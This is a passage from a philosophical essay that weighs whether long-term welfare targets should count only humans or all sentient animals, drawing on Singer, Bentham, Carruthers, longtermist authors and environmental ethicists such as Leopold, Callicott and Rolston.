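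These cases challenge some versions of Norton's hypothesis more than others. Someone who values species and ecosystems for their own sake will probably welcome the wolves and the snakes, as will many people who want a rich natural world for their grandchildren. But the elk and the rats are harmed. So a long-sighted human interest could match an ethics of ecosystems fairly closely and still conflict with an ethics that counts each animal's welfare. Treich similarly objects that the Review's measure of biodiversity, the flow of living matter an ecosystem produces, reflects how much life there is but not how well any animal lives.

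Someone who defends counting other species only through human interests can point out that elk in a park without wolves may starve, and that a planner who counts an elk's fear will have to ask whether the world should contain predators at all. Many people will find that question stranger than anything in the Dasgupta Review. Treich concedes the point about starvation and wants planners to weigh such effects case by case. He wants them to consider what predation does to prey, but he does not call for ending it.

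Treich also rejects Dasgupta's appeal to the variety of beliefs, arguing that having many rival views is no reason to ignore all but one. He adds that the "few" species that can feel include many billions of individual mammals, birds and fish. Elsewhere the Review doubts that animals can have much moral standing as individuals, on the grounds that without a grammatical language they cannot imagine what they have not experienced. Treich replies that this view of animal minds is out of date, and asks why grammar should matter more than the capacity to have experiences.

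An official review needs a starting point that citizens of different faiths can share, and Dasgupta proposes to add other values afterwards. That approach is reasonable for a report to a finance ministry, but not for choosing an ultimate aim, because there is no later stage at which to add animals' own welfare if the aim leaves it out.

### Morality among persons

Other defenders exclude animals on principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* classes Immanuel Kant and the contemporary philosopher Peter Carruthers as "indirect" theorists, who deny animals moral status but may still forbid harming them because of the effects on people.

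In his lectures on ethics, Kant considered a dog that has served its master faithfully and is now too old to work. If the master has the dog shot, Kant thought, he breaks no duty to the dog, because it cannot judge, but he damages his own kindness, which he owes to other people. The wrong therefore depends on a psychological effect, and Kant's argument would give a man who could be brutal to dogs and remain gentle with everyone else little reason to stop.

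Carruthers is a contractualist, so he takes morality to be the rules that rational agents would agree on for living together. Animals cannot propose rules or object to them, and rational agents do not need to justify rules to animals. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail quotes Carruthers's claim that the theory gives full moral standing to all human beings while "non-arbitrarily withholding" it from animals.

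Carruthers still condemns cruelty to animals because of the character it reveals. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut alone on a journey with no return, who uses her cat as a dartboard because she is bored. He thinks this is wrong because it shows that she is cruel, even though no other human will ever be worse off. This improves on Kant's argument because it doesn't depend on her later harming people. But it is hard to explain why throwing darts at a cat is cruel, when throwing them at a cork board is not, without saying that the cat's pain is bad in itself.

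The best-known objection to counting only beings that can reason is that this standard excludes some humans. Babies cannot negotiate rules, and neither can people with advanced dementia or the most severe intellectual disabilities. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that any standard of mental ability high enough to exclude every animal will also exclude some of these people. If they count anyway, that ability is not what matters, and animals with similar mental lives seem to have as good a claim to count.

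Carruthers answers that rational contractors would protect every human. No sharp line separates adults who can reason from those who can't, so a rule that tried to draw one would invite abuse, whereas everyone can tell a human from a sheep. People also love their children and ageing parents too much for a society to be stable if it left them unprotected. These are sensible reasons for a law, but they make a baby's protection depend on its usefulness to other people, and few parents would accept that as the reason torturing a baby is wrong. The contractors might also protect some animals. They don't know what they will care about and may turn out to be horrified by factory farming, so they have some reason to agree on limits to it, though the animals' protection would again depend on human sympathy.

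Contractualism also fits poorly with maximising total welfare, because anyone asked to live miserably so that the total can rise has an obvious reason to reject the arrangement. People who will live in a thousand years cannot bargain with anyone alive today or return a favour. A contractualist can include them by imagining an agreement among rational agents of every period, but that gives up reciprocity, one of the more natural reasons for leaving animals out.

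In "The Human Prejudice", the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that being human is itself a reason for people to care about one another, and that this reason doesn't depend on intelligence or on humanity's importance to the universe. It therefore covers babies and people with dementia, who don't need to have any special capacity. Singer calls preferring humans in this way "speciesism" and compares it to racism. Williams thought the comparison weak, because racists usually rely on false beliefs about other people, while concern for fellow humans requires no false belief about animals.

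Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that humans could justifiably resist, and could ask anyone who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on. In Carlier and Treich's story, aliens conquer the Earth, develop refined theories of fairness that apply only to aliens, and eat humans, with free-range humans sold at a higher price. Most readers will feel that the aliens' economists have wrongly left out human welfare.

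Both reactions can be right. Humans may be entitled to defend their own kind, as parents may put their own child first. But those parents don't have to believe that another child's pain makes the world no worse. The human-only target does require people to believe this about animals, because it ranks two futures equally if they differ only in how much animals suffer. Williams gives people a reason to take their own side, but he did not think they should be indifferent to animals, and he opposed maximising totals.

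### Putting animals into the sum

Carlier and Treich note that, in the usual examples, an impartial observer like Harsanyi's might turn out to be a slave or a disabled person, but not an animal. They think economists should at least sometimes count animals' welfare directly in the total, and they find support among philosophers. In a survey by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, 60% of ethicists rated eating the meat of mammals as morally bad to some degree, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. This is weak evidence, since people who worry about such things may be more likely to become ethicists.

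Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson built a model of this kind in 1992. People grow grain, which they can eat or feed to animals they later eat. An animal needs a certain amount of grain to survive. Extra grain improves its life without improving its meat, so farmers who serve only human appetites will not provide it. The planner gives humans and animals equal weight, and measures the value a life adds as the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level.

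Animals do not fare well in every solution. In one, people eat a great deal of meat and the animals live at the minimum level. In another, everyone is vegetarian and the farm animals never exist. If the planner wants farm animals to have better lives, a tax on meat will not achieve this. It reduces the number of animals but gives farmers no reason to feed the remaining ones better, so the government may have to regulate living conditions directly.

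Defenders of a human-only total can object to the equal weights, and Carlier and Treich agree that few people would give a rat or an insect the same weight as a human. They suggest different weights for different species, which raises the problem of how to find the right ones. But a human-only total also gives animals a weight, which is zero, and not knowing the right weight is a poor reason for choosing zero.

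## The case for counting the welfare of every sentient being

Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare doesn't require the individuals to be human. In the example of Ann, Bob and the fruit, Bob could be a dog who prefers beef to coconut. A dog's life can go better or worse for him, so we can rank prospects by how good they are for him, and the rest of the reasoning stays the same. Under the Pareto principle, a planner couldn't give the dog zero weight, because a change that helped only the dog would count as an improvement. Someone who defends maximising only human welfare can reply that the principle covers only humans. That reading is consistent, but it needs a reason, and the early utilitarians did not think there was one.

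### Bentham, Sidgwick and Singer

Bentham, in *A Utilitarian View*, an extract from a book he published in 1789, asked why the law protected people but treated animals as things. He answered that laws had grown out of mutual fear, and animals were less able than people to make anyone afraid of them. He compared their treatment to slavery, writing that the French had already recognised that black skin was no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor. He hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason. He also rejected reason and speech as the boundary, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He concluded that the question that matters about animals is "Can they suffer?"

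Bentham had no objection to eating animals. He thought people were better off for it and the animals no worse off, because they do not dread their deaths and a slaughterman can kill them faster than nature would. For someone who wants the largest total of welfare, this overlooks the pleasure the animals would have had later. If a contented hen is killed at one year old, the total falls unless an equally contented hen replaces her. Bentham also defended only the killing of animals and saw no reason why people should be free to torment them, so his argument does not excuse farming methods that make them suffer while they are alive.

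Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" for someone whose aim is happiness to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He admitted that animals' feelings are even harder to compare with ours than other people's are, but pointed out that everyone who thinks animal pain matters faces this difficulty, utilitarian or not. For example, a magistrate who fines a man for beating a donkey has made a rough judgement about how much the donkey's pain matters.

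The best-known modern version of the argument starts from equality between humans. Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, first published in 1974, observes that people differ in strength, intelligence and kindness, so equality can't mean that everyone has the same abilities. He takes it to mean that we should give each person's interests the same weight as anyone else's similar interests. If a clever person's toothache matters no more than a dull person's, it is hard to see why a pig's lack of intelligence should make its pain matter less. Only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so the rule gives us a reason not to kick a mouse along the road but no such reason for a stone.

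Singer calls this rule equal consideration of interests, and says it does not require equal treatment. In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights by arguing that the same reasoning would give rights to "brutes". Singer replies that a pig can't vote, so it makes no sense to give it a right to vote, just as it makes no sense to give a man a right to an abortion. Equal consideration can also favour an animal over a human. If a walker has one painkiller to give either to a friend with a mild headache or to a dog with a broken leg, and only their pain is at stake, the dog should get it.

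Equal consideration also doesn't imply that killing a mouse is as bad as killing a person. Singer notes that most people have plans for the future that death would cut short, which may be part of what makes killing them wrong, so he rests his case mainly on suffering. Nor is equal consideration a rule for maximising total welfare. Someone could give a pig's pain the same weight as a similar human pain and then put the worst off first, or refuse to trade one individual's pain for another's pleasure. The all-sentient target combines Singer's rule with the arguments for adding up welfare.

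### Extending the argument to the far future

*Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) points out that longtermism needs only two claims: that people can influence the long-term future, and that what happens then is very important. Neither claim limits concern to humans.

O'Brien (2024), in "The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism", sets out the standard argument for longtermism in four premises and argues that it applies to animals at least as well as to humans:

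1. Good and bad things matter equally whenever they happen.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of individuals.
3. People ought to help others effectively when they can do so without too high a cost to themselves.
4. Some actions available now or soon have a significant chance of making the long-term future better or worse.

It follows that people should try to improve the long-term future whenever this would do more good than the short-term alternatives.

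The first premise is difficult to accept for humans and reject for animals, since an hour of pain in a thousand years is either as bad as an hour of pain today or it isn't. O'Brien suggests that the premise may even be easier to accept for animals. Some of what people owe one another comes from being relatives, neighbours or fellow citizens, and those ties weaken over centuries. If duties to animals never depended on such ties, those duties do not weaken in the same way.

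The moral disagreement is about the third premise, because someone who thinks morality holds only among persons will not count hens among the "others". The second and fourth premises are forecasts, and they would be uncertain even if everyone agreed with Singer.

### How many animals there are

In their 2025 chapter *Longtermism and Animals*, the philosophers Browning and Veit base much of their case on the number of animals. They argue that if the future matters because so many people will live in it, it should matter at least as much because of the animals, since there are far more of them. The table combines their estimates with those of O'Brien and of Horta and Rozas. Most of the estimates come from research published between 2018 and 2023.

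| Animals | Estimated number | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | Alive at one time |
| Land vertebrates | 100 billion | Alive at one time |
| All vertebrates except humans | 10 trillion to over 1,000 trillion | Alive at one time |
| Land vertebrates killed for human use | Over 80 billion | Each year |
| Farmed fish killed | 90 billion | Each year |
| Wild fish caught | 1–3 trillion | Each year |
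| Invertebrates killed for human use | Up to tens of trillions | Each year |

The range for all vertebrates comes from O'Brien, and the figures for land vertebrates and invertebrates killed each year come from Horta and Rozas. The number of land vertebrates alive and both fish figures come from Browning and Veit. About 70 billion of the land animals killed each year are chickens.

On these estimates, vertebrates outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and perhaps by more than a hundred thousand to one. Nearly all of them are fish. Bristlemouths, a group of small fish, may alone number in the quadrillions. Land vertebrates outnumber people by only about ten to one, so someone who doubts that fish feel anything will find the argument from numbers much less impressive, though ten to one is still a large majority. Wild insects would raise the numbers much further, but their sentience is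 less certain, and O'Brien, like Browning and Veit, bases the main comparisons on vertebrates alone.

The number of animals alive at once is a better guide for comparing total welfare than the number killed each year, because it reflects how long the animals live as well as how many are born. Browning and Veit say that almost 75% of land vertebrates live on farms, but they appear to have divided the number slaughtered each year by the number alive at one time. This overstates the share because most farmed chickens live for only a few weeks. If 70 billion chickens a year each lived for seven weeks, fewer than 10 billion would be alive on any given day.

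### Whether they will go on outnumbering us

O'Brien accepts that people may wipe out many wild animals or stop farming animals, but he points out that longtermists work with expected numbers. As with people, a 50% chance that animals will almost disappear only halves the expected number of future animals. Anyone who expects few animals in the future has to be very confident that their numbers will fall and never recover.

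Evidence of decline is also easy to misread. In 2020 the conservation organisation WWF reported that monitored vertebrate populations had shrunk by an average of 68% since 1970. That average gives a small population of large animals the same weight as a vast population of small ones, so it does not show that 68% of vertebrates have gone. Sentient animals have lived on Earth for about half a billion years and have survived several mass extinctions. The planet should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so if humans die out, some animals will probably survive.

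### Whether their lives are bad, and whether we can change them

Whether more animals would be good or bad depends on how well they live. Sidgwick inferred that most human lives are worth living from the fact that people treat death as one of the worst evils. We have no such evidence from hens, so we have to judge from their bodies, behaviour and surroundings. On farms, these often suggest poor welfare. Browning and Veit describe broiler chickens with less than a square foot of floor each, many of them lame because breeders have selected for rapid growth, and breeding sows in stalls too narrow to turn around in. They think most of these animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment.

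O'Brien assumes that most wild animals have bad lives, which Browning and Veit doubt. The case for counting wild animals does not depend on who is right. If their lives are bad, a longer future for them means more suffering, and if their lives are good, their extinction would be a loss for the same reason ours would be.

O'Brien adds that the bad futures he fears for animals contain suffering, whereas longtermists who describe a bad human future usually mean that humanity dies out early and misses a good one. This should concern even people who doubt that creating happy lives makes the world better, because most of them still think it is bad to create miserable ones.

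Horta and Rozas describe several ways animals' lives could get worse. A larger or richer human population could eat more meat, and farms could turn to smaller creatures such as insects, so that more animals die for each tonne of food. Genetic engineers could create animals that grow faster and suffer more. They could also try to breed animals that feel less pain, but fail without anyone noticing. People could also spread animal life beyond Earth. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme conditions, crashed on the Moon. The tardigrades could not have thrived there, but scientists have discussed building whole ecosystems on Mars and sending microbes to other planets, where they might eventually evolve into something that can suffer.

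O'Brien illustrates the scale with a rough calculation. He assumes that ten trillion wild animals die each year and that each has had one minute more of suffering than of happiness, which comes to nearly 20 million years of suffering annually. If people started a similar biosphere on another planet and it lasted a billion years, the total would be nearly 20 quadrillion years. He estimates that the animals people use for food suffer for a total of 16 billion years every year, so cutting the chance of spreading wildlife to one planet by 0.1% would prevent more suffering, in expectation, than ending all of theirs for a thousand years.

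But the calculation's most important input is an assumption, that an average wild life contains more suffering than happiness. If it contained one more minute of happiness than of suffering, the same arithmetic would imply that people should seed as many planets as they could. Even on O'Brien's figures, wild animals on Earth suffer only about a thousandth as much each year as farmed ones. Spreading wildlife comes out worse only because he assumes it would continue for a billion years. His case for preventing it therefore has the same weakness as many longtermist arguments about humans, which depend on small chances of effects that last almost for ever.

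Changing how people think about animals may be a more practical way to influence the far future. O'Brien thinks the period before people settle space is especially important. If settlers leave Earth with livestock and a taste for meat, people who later give up animal farming on Earth may be unable to persuade them to do the same. If the settlers leave without animals, someone will have to reinvent animal farming in each new colony. Browning and Veit also worry about "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it, perhaps because it is built into powerful AI systems.

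These are reasonable grounds for acting early, but moral attitudes are easier to reverse than extinction, and nobody knows which of today's attitudes will last a thousand years. Kinder attitudes have also coincided with a huge expansion of intensive farming. Browning and Veit reply that population growth and the spread of intensive methods caused most of that expansion, and that things would probably be worse if attitudes had not improved. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without that improvement.

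### Tarsney's reason for leaving animals out

Christian Tarsney left animals out of his model of long-term projects for two reasons, which Browning and Veit quote. He thought it very unclear whether typical longtermist projects would help or harm animals, or by how much. He also thought that including animals would probably change his estimates by a factor of no more than ten or a hundred, though he called this "far from obvious". Such a change wouldn't matter much in a model where long-term projects come out better by a factor of a million.

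Browning and Veit reject both reasons and rely mainly on headcounts. If there are 100,000 vertebrates for every human, the animals' total welfare, whether positive or negative, is as large as humanity's even if the average animal counts for only 1/100,000 as much as a human. At a weight of 1/1,000 it is a hundred times as large, and at any higher weight it exceeds Tarsney's limit. On O'Brien's lowest estimate of a thousand vertebrates per human, the average animal would have to count for a tenth as much as a human to reach that limit. It is difficult to decide how much an animal's experience counts compared with a human's, but Browning and Veit think any weight low enough to make animals unimportant is implausible.

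This is a good answer to the claim that animals contribute little to the world's total welfare, but a weaker answer to Tarsney, who was estimating how much difference a project makes. If a project saves humanity from a pandemic, the only animals that affect its value are those whose lives change because humanity survives. Deep-ocean fish that would have lived the same way anyway add nothing to its value, however many there are.

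Counting those animals could still overturn the result by turning a benefit into a harm. In the invented Crowded future, farm animals outnumber people by only five to one, and their suffering cancels the entire human gain. If they suffered slightly more, a project that brought this future about would do more harm than good. A change from plus 100 to minus 100 leaves the size of the estimate the same, so a limit of one or two orders of magnitude does not rule out a change of sign.

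Even a factor of ten can matter if humanity never leaves Earth. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures for that case, preventing pandemics does slightly less good per dollar than providing bednets, so multiplying the value of prevention by ten would put it well ahead.

Tarsney's doubt about whether longtermist projects help or harm animals is harder to answer. Human survival might spread animal farming across the galaxy, or it might preserve the only species that could ever relieve suffering in the wild. O'Brien considers both possibilities, and the evidence doesn't show which is more likely. But a planner who doesn't know whether a project will help or harm most of those it affects has a reason to investigate, or to prefer projects whose effects on animals are clearer, such as ending the worst farming practices, and no reason to treat the unknown effect as zero.

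### Settling space and creating digital minds

Longtermists get their largest estimates of future lives from space settlement and digital minds, and settlers might leave animals behind. If 10¹⁵ vertebrates were alive on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, they would live a total of 10²⁴ years. In the largest of Newberry's scenarios, digital minds across the Milky Way live 10⁴⁵ lives. Earth's animals would then have a negligible share of all future welfare, on any plausible view of how much a fish can feel.

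Browning and Veit concede that they have no simple reply. They suggest that settlers might raise animals for protein or build ecosystems to make planets habitable, and that even a small founding population would soon grow large. O'Brien argues that people could also create digital animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million. If the cost of a digital mind rises in proportion to its neurons, more than 1,200 digital mice could be made for the cost of one digital human, and a programmer trying to maximise pleasure might choose the mice.

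Here too, animals outnumber people in expectation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that settlers take no animals and a 10% chance that they take, or later breed, 100,000 for each person. The expected number is 10,000 animals per settler. But the 10% is invented, and any other figure would be too. This part of the dispute depends on forecasts of technology and tastes in the very distant future, for which neither side has much evidence.

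Counting only humans would not be justified even if animals became a tiny minority. Digital minds might be unlike both humans and animals, but Horta and Rozas argue that if such minds can suffer, the reasons for counting animals apply to them too. In a future full of such minds, a target that counted only humans could leave out most welfare. Greaves and MacAskill's broad use of "human" avoids this problem, but the word then no longer refers to a single species.

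Browning and Veit add that learning to take animals seriously may prepare people to take digital minds seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* cautions, however, that concern for animals may not carry over to artificial beings, and that if those beings will be the majority, campaigning for them directly may be more effective.

### Helping humans first

Many people who care about animals still think that human welfare should come first for now. One reason, given by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, is that people who receive help go on to work, invent things and help others, so the benefits can grow over time, whereas a pig that receives a painkiller feels better and the benefits end there. O'Brien agrees about the painkiller but thinks some other ways of helping animals have lasting benefits. Replacing factory farming with meat grown from cells would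 spare animals for as long as the change lasted, even though the animals would have done nothing to bring it about.

Another reason is that people who are safe and well off may have more attention to spare for other species. Browning and Veit think this could be true, but only a comparison that includes animals' welfare could show it. They also warn that people have an interest in believing it. Horta and Rozas add that moral progress depends on people arguing for it. If everyone stopped speaking up for animals because they expected later generations to do better, later generations probably wouldn't. O'Brien cites MacAskill's argument that even the abolition of slavery was not inevitable.

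A simple model shows what putting human survival first would have to assume. Let s be the chance that humanity survives, and p the chance that a surviving humanity treats animals well. Suppose that good treatment adds A to animals' total welfare, bad treatment subtracts A, and human extinction leaves the total unchanged. The expected effect on animals is

s[pA − (1 − p)A] = sA(2p − 1).

If p is below one half, making human survival more likely makes things worse for animals in expectation. If s is 0.9 and p is 0.6, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.002A, while raising the chance of good treatment by one point adds 0.018A, nine times as much. People's own welfare is a further reason to protect humanity, and adding a point to the chance of survival may take far fewer resources than adding a point to the chance of good treatment. But a planner who cares about animals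 would need to know what resources each requires before deciding to leave animals until later.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, gave a more persuasive version of the argument in a comment on O'Brien's article. Ord says animals matter a great deal, but he concentrates on humanity because humans are the only moral agents we know of. If they die out, nothing we know of will try to make the future better for anyone. He would protect humanity first and then think carefully about what to do with its power, and he agrees that preventing bad values towards animals from becoming permanent could also be very important. O'Brien likewise recommends reducing the risk of human extinction, because without people there is little prospect of ending suffering in the wild.

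Ord and O'Brien therefore disagree more about what to do first than about what matters, and better forecasts could bring them closer together. A defender of the human-only target might support the same work against pandemics for a different reason. If it became clear that a richer and safer humanity would treat animals worse, people who had put humans first for the animals' sake would have to change their plans, but a defender of the human-only target would have no reason to.

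## The case that a welfare total leaves out nature and individual rights

The human-only and all-sentient targets both rank futures by a single sum of welfare. Some critics think this is a mistake whoever is counted. They argue that forests, species and other living things have value apart from anyone's welfare. They also object that a sum can rise while some individuals suffer terribly, because it depends only on the amount of welfare and not on who has it.

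### The last man

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, environmental ethics became a separate branch of philosophy in the early 1970s, when philosophers began to ask whether nature has value of its own. Richard Routley gave the field its best-known example in 1973. In it, the last man to survive the collapse of the world kills every animal and plant he can. Nobody will ever miss what he destroys, but Routley thought the man was plainly acting wrongly, even if he killed painlessly.

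Routley was attacking a rule he considered basic to Western ethics and called "basic (human) chauvinism", under which people may do as they like if they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, argues that the example shows less than it seems to. If the man acts wrongly, the rule is false, but we don't yet know what should replace it. The example also doesn't commit anyone to the view that living things have value in themselves, because Routley made a claim about what the man may do. But if the act is wrong, the reason can't be that people lose something useful, since we can suppose that the destruction happens after the man's own death.

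The example as it stands counts against the human-only target, because the sum of human welfare is the same whatever the man does. It works less well against the all-sentient target, which counts any pleasure the animals would have had later. Someone who thinks, like O'Brien, that most wild animals have bad lives might conclude that the man improves the world. To test the all-sentient target, suppose every animal has already died and none will ever evolve again. The last person, on their deathbed, can set off a device that will destroy the remaining plants. No welfare is at stake, but many people still think it would be wrong to set it off.

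G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, used a similar example in 1903 against Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to aim at natural beauty that no human could ever contemplate. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets, the other a single heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. His example challenges a welfare total more directly than Routley's does, because it concerns which outcome is better rather than what someone may do. But Lamb notes that Moore later changed his mind and held that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling. Even in 1903, Moore thought unseen beauty had negligible value compared with someone's awareness of beauty.

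### What a welfarist can say

A welfarist can agree that something is wrong with the last man but locate the fault in his character. Anyone who would wipe out a living landscape for no reason is callous, and callous people usually do harm. The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1995) objects in *Duties to Endangered Species* that there is nothing wrong with destroying a valueless thing, so this explanation already assumes that living things have value. Carruthers faces a similar problem with his astronaut and her cat, but the cat's pain is an obvious reason not to throw darts at it. It is much harder to say what the reason would be for sparing a fern.

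The example is also hard to believe fully. In real life, plants feed animals, and whatever survives a disaster may evolve into something that can feel. Our sense that burning the last forest is wrong may come from that experience and persist even when a philosopher tells us to assume otherwise. If welfare is getting what one wants, the man may also be harming people who died hoping that nature would outlast them. These explanations are plausible, but a critic could use the same method to explain away many of the intuitions welfarists rely on.

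Defenders of human-centred value sometimes rely on a definition, for example that "value" simply means value to people. Routley and Routley object in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that such a definition assumes what is in dispute, and that ordinary usage does not restrict the word this way.

Accepting that nature has some value of its own might change little in practice. In a wildfire, for example, nearly everyone would save people before trees. The idea could matter more in the distant future, because a world built to maximise welfare might contain hardly any wild nature.

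### The land ethic

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, proposed an ethic that starts from nature as a whole. *The Land Ethic* (Leopold, 1949) begins with Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls. Nobody thought he had done wrong, because the girls were his property. Leopold thought people now treated land the same way, and that ethics should expand to include soils, waters, plants and animals. Humans would be ordinary members of this wider community rather than its conquerors. An action would be right if it tended to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tended otherwise.

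Leopold didn't trust self-interest to protect nature. In 1933, Wisconsin farmers were losing their topsoil, and the public offered them labour and materials if they followed certain practices for five years. Afterwards, the farmers kept only the practices that were profitable. This is good evidence against relying on private profit, but weaker evidence against maximising total human welfare, which would also count the harm that floods did to neighbours and that lost soil did to the farmers' grandchildren. Wildflowers that nobody can use are a better example for Leopold. He doubted that more than 5% of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use.

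J. Baird Callicott, an American philosopher, developed Leopold's maxim into a holist theory, which values the whole community first and its members according to what they contribute to it. In *Animal Liberation* (1980), he argued that a honeybee, which does vital work in nature, has a stronger claim to moral attention than a rabbit, although the rabbit is more sensitive. He applied the same reasoning to people, suggesting that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, and called the world's population, then four billion, a disaster for the living community.

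The American philosopher Tom Regan called the land ethic "environmental fascism", and William Aiken thought it would make killing 90% of humanity a duty. In a later essay, *The Land Ethic*, Callicott replies that Leopold meant to add to our existing duties, not replace them, just as becoming a citizen does not cancel anyone's duties to their parents. He offers two rules for when duties conflict. Duties to closer and older communities come first, but stronger interests can reverse that order. Parents should therefore feed their own children before other people's, but they shouldn't buy their own luxuries while children nearby go without food.

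Callicott applies the rules to logging in the old forests of the American north-west, which threatened the spotted owl. The first rule favours the loggers because they are human. The second favours the owl and the forest because they face destruction, while money can largely compensate the loggers for their losses. This theory is much more humane than the one he published in 1980, and in 1998 he said he repudiated many of his earlier conclusions. But to use the rules, a planner must compare a forest's interest in surviving with a person's interest in a job, and it is unclear how to do that when a forest has no feelings about what happens to it.

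Ecologists have also abandoned the idea that nature tends towards a stable balance, since fires, storms and droughts constantly change ecosystems. Callicott therefore revised Leopold's maxim to permit disturbances "at normal spatial and temporal scales". On this account, extinction is natural, but its present rate is far from normal. However, it isn't obvious that what is normal in nature is a good moral standard, since for most of history it was normal for a large share of children to die young, which few people would want to preserve.

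### Species and single organisms

Rolston argues that people have duties to species themselves, not only to the people who benefit from those species. One of his examples is the tidal shore beggar's-tick, an increasingly rare plant that looks much like its common relatives, weeds with seeds that stick to clothing. It probably has no use, and people might be glad to see it go. Rolston still thinks they have a duty to save it, because a species is a living line of descent that may have lasted millions of years, while each plant carries it on only for a while.

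Rolston admits that a species is an odd thing to have duties to. It can't feel or care about anything, and about 98% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. Biologists even disagree about where one species ends and another begins, as with two rare mallows in Illinois and Virginia. He replies that mountains also have fuzzy edges but are still real. That answers the doubt about whether species exist, but it doesn't explain why their survival matters if no individual is better off.

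The philosopher Paul Taylor rejected Leopold's holism and placed value in individual organisms, because only individuals are alive. Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, defended an attitude of respect towards the natural world as the basis of a life-centred ethics. The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* explain that his view, called biocentrism, gives every organism equal inherent worth, whether or not it can feel.

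Gene Spitler objected that Taylor's biocentrism would make killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person. Taylor (1983), in *In Defense of Biocentrism*, rejected the charge. His system lets people defend themselves against dangerous organisms and pursue some of their own aims at other organisms' expense, but they must make amends. The notes *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism* suggest that a timber company owes more than a software company, and that someone who clears land for a house owes more than a driver who kills a dozen insects. These rules make it possible to live by the theory, but they also make it seem less committed to equal worth, since few people would let a company kill humans and then make amends by setting aside land for others.

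### Shooting goats to save a plant

Suppose settlers released goats on an island, and 2,000 goats are now eating the last 300 plants of a species that grows nowhere else. The only way to save the plants is to shoot the goats. Leopold and Rolston would have good reason to shoot, since the goats belong to a common species and are destroying a unique one. Taylor's principle of equal worth gives the plants no extra weight for being rare. Someone who thinks each goat has a right to life would leave the goats alone. A planner who counts the welfare of all sentient beings would ask how well the goats live, how much the shooting would hurt and whether they would starve anyway. A planner who counts only human welfare would ask how much people care about the plant.

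Culling is less disputed when the animals are struggling. If deer have no predators and are running out of food, shooting some of them may spare many others from starvation. Callicott thinks such a cull can be a duty because it protects the forest, and a planner who counts only welfare may support it for the deer's sake. Callicott and the planner disagree when the animals are thriving. In Callicott's example, a farmer lets dairy cows into a steep wood above a trout stream. The cows enjoy the shade and the varied diet, but they ruin the wood and the stream.

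Callicott concluded in 1980 that animal liberation and environmental ethics rest on incompatible foundations. Jamieson replied that someone who gives moral standing only to creatures that feel can still value ecosystems for their own sake, as people value works of art. This would bring the two movements together on many issues, but it would not settle whether the plant is worth the deaths of 2,000 goats.

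### A higher total with a minority sacrificed

Even someone who thinks that only welfare matters may object to adding it up. The American political philosopher John Rawls made this objection famous in "A Theory of Justice" (1971), writing that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It is sensible to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person has the discomfort and the benefit. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer the harm and another enjoy the benefit.

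In a hypothetical example of this, a government can force 20,000 people to work in a dangerous mine, which will make life slightly better for a million others. The table shows lifetime welfare and the sum of its square roots, which is one way to give extra weight to the worse off.

| | Without the mine | With the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 1,000,000 others | 49 | 50 |
| Each of 20,000 miners | 49 | 4 |
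| **Total welfare** | 49,980,000 | **50,080,000** |
| **Sum of square roots** | **7,140,000** | 7,111,000 |

The mine raises the total by 100,000, so a planner who wants the highest total will open it. The total rises by the same amount if a medical experiment produces the human gains and 20,000 pigs lose 45 units each. Counting the pigs' welfare does not protect them, because the human gains still outweigh their losses. If the planner counts only humans, the experiment's net gain rises to one million.

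Defenders of the total can reply that real mines are not like this. Paying volunteers or buying machines would usually do more good than using force, and a government with the power to enslave people will probably abuse it. An extra dollar also does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising welfare generally favours sharing wealth. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* accordingly defends utilitarianism against the charge that it cares too little about equality. These are good reasons to expect a sensible utilitarian government to respect rights. But the miners would then be safe only as long as enslaving them didn't increase total welfare, and Rawls thought justice should not depend on such calculations.

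If the government chose the miners by lottery, each person would have a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 45, an average gain of about 0.1. Harsanyi's impartial observer would accept the gamble. Rawls thought people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it would refuse to risk such a bad outcome, and would protect basic liberties first. He applied this reasoning only to humans, and dealt with later generations through a separate principle of saving. The lottery also gives the pigs no chance of benefiting.

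### Rights and capabilities for animals

Regan extended the objection to animals in "The Case for Animal Rights" (1983). He thought utilitarians treat individuals like cups, which matter only for the sweet or bitter liquid they hold. If someone kills a contented hen and replaces her with another, the amount of liquid is the same and a utilitarian has nothing to regret. Regan thought the cup itself has value. He argued that any creature with beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of its own future is "the subject of a life", and that all such creatures have equal inherent value. He was confident that this includes normal mammals over a year old. He concluded that it is wrong to farm them or experiment on them, however large the benefits.

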